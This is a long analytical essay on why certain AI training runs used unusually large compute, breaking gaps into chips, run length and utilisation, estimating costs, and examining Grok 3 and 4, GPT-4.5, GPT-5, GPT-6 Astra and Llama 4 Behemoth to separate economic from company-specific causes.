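A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mainly on two possible outliers, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could then match them with far less compute, which would look like very fast progress. If the commenter is right, inefficient algorithms are one reason some models use unusually large amounts of compute. A researcher can look for this inefficiency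 by checking whether other models from the same period reached similar scores with much less compute.

The training compute needed in Go fell at a comparable rate. The 40-fold reduction from AlphaGo Zero in late 2017 to KataGo in 2020 corresponds to a three- to fivefold reduction a year. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a high outlier partly because DeepMind trained it before researchers had found ways to get a similar result with less compute.

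Some improvements make large runs more attractive because they help most at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer reduces the compute needed for large runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while multi-query attention, a later change that mainly makes models cheaper to run, did not reduce training compute. Suppose a new method is equivalent to having 2 times as much compute for a university group's run of 10^21 FLOP, and 20 times as much for a company's run of 10^25 FLOP. The company then has more reason to scale up, so the gap between the largest runs and ordinary ones may widen.

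The effects of compute and algorithms can be hard to separate, as OpenAI's recent models show. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

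A sudden improvement in algorithms could produce this pattern, but so could much larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that both contributed. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime at once. gw presents this as the default hypothesis. Testing it would require knowing each model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

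## Finding causes in money and hardware

Self-play, scaling laws and reinforcement learning can make a very large training run worthwhile, but a developer still needs the chips and the money. With enough detail about two runs, the hardware formula can also show how much of the difference in their compute comes from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the training time.

### Splitting a gap into its factors

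Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, while a university group uses 64 of the same chips for 30 days. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and both runs achieve 40% of it. The company's total is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The group's total is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, each factor has a definite share of the gap.

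| Factor | Company | University group | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 64 | 1,563 | 3.19 |
| Peak speed per chip | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Days | 90 | 30 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Total | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4,688 | 3.67 |

The difference in the number of chips accounts for 87% of the gap on the logarithmic scale. Even if the group had run its chips for 90 days, as the company did, the company would still have used more than 1,500 times as much compute.

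Real models show a similar pattern. In its work on OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 2,048 chips with the same peak speed for about 54 days. At those midpoints, GPT-4.5 used 31 times as many chips for 2.2 times as long. If it achieved 40% utilisation, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 35%, it used 80 times as much compute, and the number of chips accounts for more than three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale.

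This calculation gives GPT-4.5 about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the 6.4 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's June 2025 list. Utilisation would have to be as low as 10% to match the lower figure. Even the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so GPT-4.5 may well have passed 10^26.

Chip speed rarely explains a gap between models of the same year, because leading developers tend to use chips of similar generations. It matters more between models released several years apart. An H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which adds 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute with the same number of chips.

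### What has driven growth since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

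The three rates multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for training compute. They differ because each trend uses a different sample of models, depending on which details developers disclosed. Utilisation may also have improved by a factor of 1.1 a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models, and its 90% interval includes the possibility of no improvement.

Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. This fits the illustration above, in which cluster size matters more the closer a model is to the top.

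Data on the machines support this account. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, because they used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. The compute used in training runs grew faster than the machines' performance because developers also made the runs longer.

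### Why runs stop getting longer

A developer can't keep increasing compute just by training for longer. Suppose it has a fixed release date and must choose its chips and algorithms before training starts. An earlier start gives more training time, but a later start gives better chips and algorithms. The useful compute from the run is proportional to:

L × e^(−g × L)

L is the length of the run in years, and g is the rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. The result is largest when L equals 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient:

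g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40, so L = 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

An 18-month run that ended on the same date would deliver only 70% as much useful compute as the 8.6-month run, even though it used the chips for about twice as long. A 12-month run would deliver 94%, so a run can exceed the optimal length by a few months and lose little useful compute.

Epoch AI's interval for the limit is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the best length would be under six months. With better chips alone and no algorithmic progress, it would be more than three years. Epoch AI also assumes that developers cannot adopt better methods during a run, but thinks they can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort.

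Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing, the compute used in the largest runs would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2, unless developers made up the difference, for example by using more chips.

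The limit also helps explain outliers. Extending a training run from one month to nine multiplies compute by only nine, so a model that used a hundred times as much compute as its contemporaries was almost always trained on a much larger cluster.

### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI estimates the cost of training by dividing the total FLOP by the number one chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the price of a chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the company in the illustration would pay $432 million and the university group about $92,000.

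The table gives cost estimates for five models. The first three are the rough outside estimates that Sevilla and colleagues cite. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $35 million | 9 × 10^15 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 6 × 10^22 | $12 million | 5 × 10^15 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $4.6 million | 7 × 10^16 |
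| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | 1 × 10^18 |

Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Its training cost about 107 times as much, and each dollar bought 15 times as many operations. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

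AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used almost the same amount of compute, but their estimated costs differ by a factor of more than seven. Much of that difference probably comes from how people estimated the costs. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses the number of games and the thinking time per move to calculate the cost of replicating DeepMind's experiments on rented Google TPU chips.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates hardware costs for 124 models by spreading the purchase price of graphics chips over two years of use. Its highest estimate is $3.27 million, for Google's Minerva. AlphaGo Zero is also in the data, so by this method it cost less than a tenth of $35 million. Epoch AI warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

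The cost of training the largest models has risen steadily, whichever method researchers use to estimate it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They expected the most expensive publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At Grok 4's rate of 10^18 FLOP per dollar, GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $900 million, close to that forecast, although its actual price per operation is unknown.

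### Why the list price can mislead

A cloud company's hourly price includes its profit margin. Developers that own their chips don't pay this margin, and those that rent in bulk usually negotiate a lower price. Google also designs its own chips, so it may pay less per hour of use, but it has already paid to develop several generations of them.

For hardware that a developer owns, Cottier and colleagues count only the value it loses during the training run. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive. A three-month run therefore uses up about 8% of the hardware's initial value, and electricity adds a little to the cost. This method puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million. Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average.

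Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much as the training run. The purchase price is the better guide to who can attempt such a run, because a developer without its own chips or a long-term contract can't pay for just the 8% it uses. A company that already has the chips can justify the same run much more easily.

Hardware is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff's pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, while energy made up only 2 to 6%.

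Using chips can also cost their owner more than the usual rental price, because the owner gives up what the chips could have earned elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. That comes to at most $5.70 per H100-hour. At this price, the chip-hours for Grok 4 would have been worth up to $1.4 billion, nearly three times the estimate in the table.

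### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The data centre that Anthropic rented was Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built to train its own models. It is in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. R&D World reports that xAI used temporary generators for power and Tesla batteries to smooth out surges, and had to fix mismatched firmware and faulty cables.

Colossus began operating in August 2024. By March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts of power and had cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware, making it the leading system in Pilz and colleagues' data. The chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis called it the largest fully operational single cluster, not counting Google, which trains across several data centres.

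xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) says that the model used ten times the compute of earlier state-of-the-art models. Epoch AI lists it as the first model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The later estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 is about nine times the figure for GPT-4o and 12 times the figure for xAI's own Grok-2, so the claim is plausible. If GPT-4.5, released the same month, took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, however, Grok 3 was much less isolated than it appeared.

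The table compares Grok 3 with three smaller rivals, using xAI's published scores with reasoning turned off. GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 75.4% | 57.0% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
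| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 53.6% | 32.3% | 72.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 65.0% | 40.2% | 78.0% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.1% | 33.1% | 75.9% | 24.9% |

Grok 3 beat all three on every test, by widely varying margins. With about 100 times DeepSeek-V3's compute, it scored 24 points higher in programming but only 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V3 also beat GPT-4o on three of the four tests with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's estimated compute. Google's Gemini 2.0, which has no compute estimate, scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on SimpleQA. Higher compute went with better results here, but differences in compute were a poor predictor of the differences in scores.

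Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and xAI put most of the extra compute into reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this stage used ten times as much compute as it had for Grok 3. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning on the 200,000-chip cluster "at pretraining scale", and new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as efficient. xAI also collected checkable tasks from many fields besides mathematics and programming.

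What "pretraining scale" means affects the estimate. Suppose both models had the same amount of pretraining.

- If reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took as many FLOP as pretraining, Grok 4 used 1.8 times as much compute as Grok 3, or 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP.
- If it took as much chip-time but the chips did only a fifth as much arithmetic per hour, because generating text leaves them waiting for memory, the ratio is 1.2 and the total is 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

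Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 lies between the two.

Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Multiplying the chip-hours by rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour gives about $490 million, and adding hardware depreciation to electricity costs gives the same figure. Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests largely on vague public statements from xAI, so their agreement supports only the price per hour. Together, the FLOP and chip-hour estimates imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is high for a run with so much reinforcement learning, unless xAI did some of the work with 8-bit numbers.

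Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. A speculative estimate puts Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 Heavy became the first model to pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It processes several hypotheses in parallel, so part of that result came from compute used after training.

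### Who has the compute

Companies owned about 80% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China about 15%. These shares are uncertain because the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and adding one large system could shift them.

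The two countries' largest sites also differ widely in capacity. As of November 2026, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute a developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents out much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

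| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller share than the memo does.

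### Does having more compute predict the largest runs?

American developers made 79% of the models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's June 2025 list and Chinese developers made 12%, close to the two countries' shares of supercomputer performance. The two sets of figures are not fully independent, because Pilz and colleagues found some of the supercomputers through Epoch AI's records of notable models.

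Any given run also requires a minimum cluster size. Fitting the 70 million H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP into nine months would take roughly 11,000 H100s, far more than most universities have.

Among the developers above that minimum, total compute is a much weaker predictor of the size of training runs. xAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025 but produced the year's largest known run. Anthropic had about twice as much, yet most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied Grok 4's chip-hours in about six days. Missing estimates for OpenAI and Google weaken this comparison, but the capacity figures show that several companies could have matched Grok 4.

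The largest training runs have also grown more slowly than the largest data centres. The record capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, the record would have quadrupled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while the largest known training run grew only by a factor of 1.9.

An older case shows even more clearly that having the hardware is different from deciding to use it for a large training run. In January 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100 chips. At the 25% utilisation that OpenAI achieved, Summit could have trained GPT-3 in about four days, more than a year before OpenAI released it. The laboratory used Summit mainly for scientific research.

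## Finding causes in company decisions

A company with enough chips for a record training run can instead use them for smaller experiments or to serve customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference (running finished models for users). Two companies with similar chips can train models of very different sizes if they make this choice differently.

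### How companies divide their compute

Companies rarely say how they divide their compute, so most of the evidence comes from leaked financial documents and stock-market filings. The table combines figures that Epoch AI collected for four companies. "R&D" includes both experiments and final training runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D |
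|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | not known |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video generator, Hailuo. Leaving Hailuo out lowers the share to about 12%.

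OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in total. GPT-4.5 alone accounted for about $390 million, if we take the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, training time and price. It probably trained from May to September 2024, when OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 H100s, so the run may have used almost a third of the company's chips. A run can take up much of a company's computing capacity for a few months and still be a small part of its spending for the year.

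A research budget is therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 billion would pay for 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 14 times the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5.

The 9.6% share for final runs is uncertain. News reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the full amount would be $4 billion and the share would fall to about 7%.

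The share used by final runs is probably higher when measured in FLOP, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments. If final runs achieved 40% utilisation and experiments 20%, a tenth of the spending going to final runs would buy 18% of the operations.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. The rough estimate of $900 million for GPT-6 Astra would be less than 2% of that.

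Anthropic also uses most of its compute for research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

In September 2026 Anthropic published more detail in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research. Outsiders can't tell from these percentages how much went to final training runs, and a single week would be a poor sample anyway because a large run lasts for months.

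### Why experiments take most of the budget

A final training run uses thousands of chips for months, and a mistake in the method can waste all of that compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need experiments to make sure the algorithm is right before they commit to the large run. Another Anthropic researcher gives the same reason for experimenting first in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Developers also use R&D compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release.

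Suppose a company could either put its whole research budget into one training run with existing methods, or spend 90% on experiments and 10% on the run. The second plan produces a better model only if the experiments make training more than ten times as efficient. That would be hard to achieve in a year, since Ho and colleagues estimated that the whole industry's work improved efficiency sixfold a year. But the company can use what it learns in every later model, so the experiments can be worthwhile even if the first model is worse than the one it would have trained with the full budget.

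Successful experiments can also make a company's final training runs look small. Anthropic may be an example, since most of its 2026 models used at most 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI tools give companies a further reason to do more experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so when tools make them more productive, extra compute becomes more valuable. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to:

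(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, or twice as fast if the company also doubles its R&D compute. The exponents are assumptions, but any model in which labour and compute complement each other gives a similar incentive.

Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy methods that already work or train on a leading model's output. Epoch AI tested this idea by comparing how much of each company's R&D compute spending went to final training runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, which fits the idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

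### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published training compute figures for either model. The fullest explanation is Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

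| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Equal performance with newer methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

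The same costs explain why OpenAI would spend additional money on post-training rather than pretraining. Tripling a $2 million post-training stage costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for a $200 million pretraining run. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped there. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept post-training a smaller model until the total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks three limits ruled this out:

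- Post-training needs many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model because the model has to attempt each task.
- It also needs high-quality tasks and data, which take time to design and collect.
- OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at GPT-5, so by 2025 OpenAI had already done one large training run without getting the model it wanted.

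A shortage of chips also made a much larger run unattractive. A run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP or more. Finishing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take about 325,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so the run would have taken 84% of them. You's estimates were higher for OpenAI's chips and lower for the run, but You still thought that tying up about half of the chips would have been "pretty irresponsible".

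Serving costs may have mattered too, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

The account fits the known facts, but it is an inference about OpenAI's reasons. Transformer's article doesn't independently support it, because the article's author used Epoch AI's analysis as a key source and had helped edit that analysis.

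### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training stage would grow to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it then would cost as much as tripling a large pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

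The prediction appears to have been right. Our World in Data puts GPT-6 Astra's training compute at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which can be compared with three figures for GPT-4.5.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra divided by GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's June 2025 list | 6.4 × 10^25 | 15 |
| Midpoints for chips and training time | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 |
| High ends for chips and training time | 5.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 |

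The number of chips supports this result without relying on the FLOP estimate for GPT-6 Astra. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. They were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H100s used for GPT-4.5. PC Gamer describes the 100,000 as server racks, but each rack holds 72 chips, so an estimate based on that description would be 72 times too high.

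Epoch AI's reasoning is harder to check than its prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much compute each took. The growth in compute could have come mostly from pretraining, as in earlier generations, or from reinforcement learning. It was also far below the old pace, since GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, and two generations of 100-fold growth would have meant 10,000 times as much.

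You also predicted that no developer would do a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. No public estimate contradicts this so far, though GPT-6 Astra's training compute, including reinforcement learning, came within about 6% of that figure.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest case of a very large training run that did not produce a leading model. It has about two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which would require about 36 trillion tokens.

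Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, before it had finished training. *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, quotes the company calling Behemoth its most powerful model yet "to serve as a teacher for our new models". In May, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and that Meta had postponed its release until at least the autumn.

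According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Analytics India Magazine, Meta finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Behemoth an "epic fail".

Epoch AI notes that Behemoth did not clearly beat rival companies' best models on benchmarks, and uses this to reconcile two findings about growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, which would multiply it by 56 over the two and a half years after GPT-4. But most state-of-the-art models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Both findings can be true if the models trained with the most compute are often not the most capable.

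Lohn drew a similar conclusion about Grok 4, saying that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result because spending money is easier than finding better algorithms. If that is right, unusually high compute can be a sign that a company is behind on methods. But an outsider who sees only high compute and modest scores can't tell whether the cause is weak algorithms, poor data or failed post-training.

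Behemoth's benchmark scores may also understate its value to Meta. If it helped train better smaller models, their scores would reflect some of the return on Behemoth's compute, although their compute figures would exclude that compute. Behemoth is on public lists only because Meta announced it early. Other companies may have abandoned runs of the same size without disclosing them, so the known models probably make large runs look more successful than they are.

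### Motives that companies state and motives that outsiders infer

Meta's plan to use Behemoth as a teacher is a documented motive. So is DeepMind's aim of doing without human knowledge in AlphaGo Zero.

Prestige, by contrast, is an inferred motive. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity helped to justify AlphaGo Zero's cost. This is a reasonable guess, since the program had no customers and DeepMind trained the larger version even though the smaller one had easily beaten an earlier AlphaGo. But researchers who wanted to know how far self-play could go would have done the same, so we can't tell from the size of the run which motive mattered more.

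Competition can lead a company to use more compute or less. xAI entered the field late and advertised Grok 3's tenfold lead in compute, while OpenAI, under pressure to release something better quickly, probably chose a smaller run for GPT-5. A researcher who attributes an outlier to competition should therefore explain why competition led to a larger run rather than an earlier release.

Serving costs give a company a reason to use fewer parameters, but not necessarily less training compute, since it can train a smaller model on more data. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a model with 100 times the training compute has 10 times the parameters and costs about 10 times as much per token to run.

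Anthropic appears to put research ahead of customers when chips are short. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this made it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A podcast summary is weak evidence, but Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 is consistent with that account.

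Secrecy is a well-documented motive for withholding information. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redaction doesn't show that secrecy leads companies to train larger or smaller models.

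### Telling organisational causes from economic ones

Economic causes, such as chip prices or the expected gain from a larger run, should affect similar companies in similar ways, whereas organisational causes, such as a deadline, a failed project or a leader's conviction, are specific to one company.

The easiest way to tell whether companies shared a cause is to compare rivals at the same date. Most leading models of 2025 used much less compute than the old trend implied, which supports a shared economic cause, cheap gains from post-training. Meta and xAI still trained larger models, so companies could decide differently under the same economic conditions. The timing of GPT-5 looks more specific to OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 had already fallen short of expectations.

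Looking at what happens when a constraint eases also helps. OpenAI's chip capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, and its next major model took more compute. Both Epoch AI's explanation and gw's hypothesis, that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years, failed, and then solved the problem, predict this increase. Dated records of OpenAI's pretraining runs could distinguish between them. A series of large runs that OpenAI started and abandoned would support gw's hypothesis, while internal forecasts that favoured post-training, with no such runs, would support Epoch AI's explanation.

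The reports of Behemoth's poor results came before Meta announced its superintelligence lab, so the reorganisation can't have caused the original delay, though it may have ended the testing. Internal test scores from before and after the announcement would show whether Meta gave up on a model that was still improving.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, type and other details, such as the model involved, and publish a summary. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same logs would show when a company moved chips from a large training run to experiments or serving customers.

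Chip use is also relatively easy to audit. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Logs of chip use would show what a company did and when, but evidence of its reasons would have to come from the forecasts and test results its managers had at the time.

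## Using outliers in forecasts and compute thresholds

An outlier's weight in a forecast should depend partly on its cause. A model that used unusually large amounts of compute because of a new training method may show where other developers are heading, since they can copy the method. An outlier that came from a decision specific to one company, such as Meta's Behemoth, is weaker evidence about the next large run. When the cause is unclear, a forecaster can run the calculation with and without the outlier and publish both results.

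### Forecasts with and without the outliers

In Epoch AI's 2024 update, the compute of the largest models grew 3.3 times a year after January 2018 with the two AlphaGo models in the data, and 4.2 times without them. A five-year forecast at the higher rate is more than three times as large.

Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 puts the first model of 10^27 FLOP in June 2026 at the lower growth rate and in January 2026 at the higher one. No known model had reached that size by either date. The higher rate matched the estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025 almost exactly, so the error came from slower growth after that.

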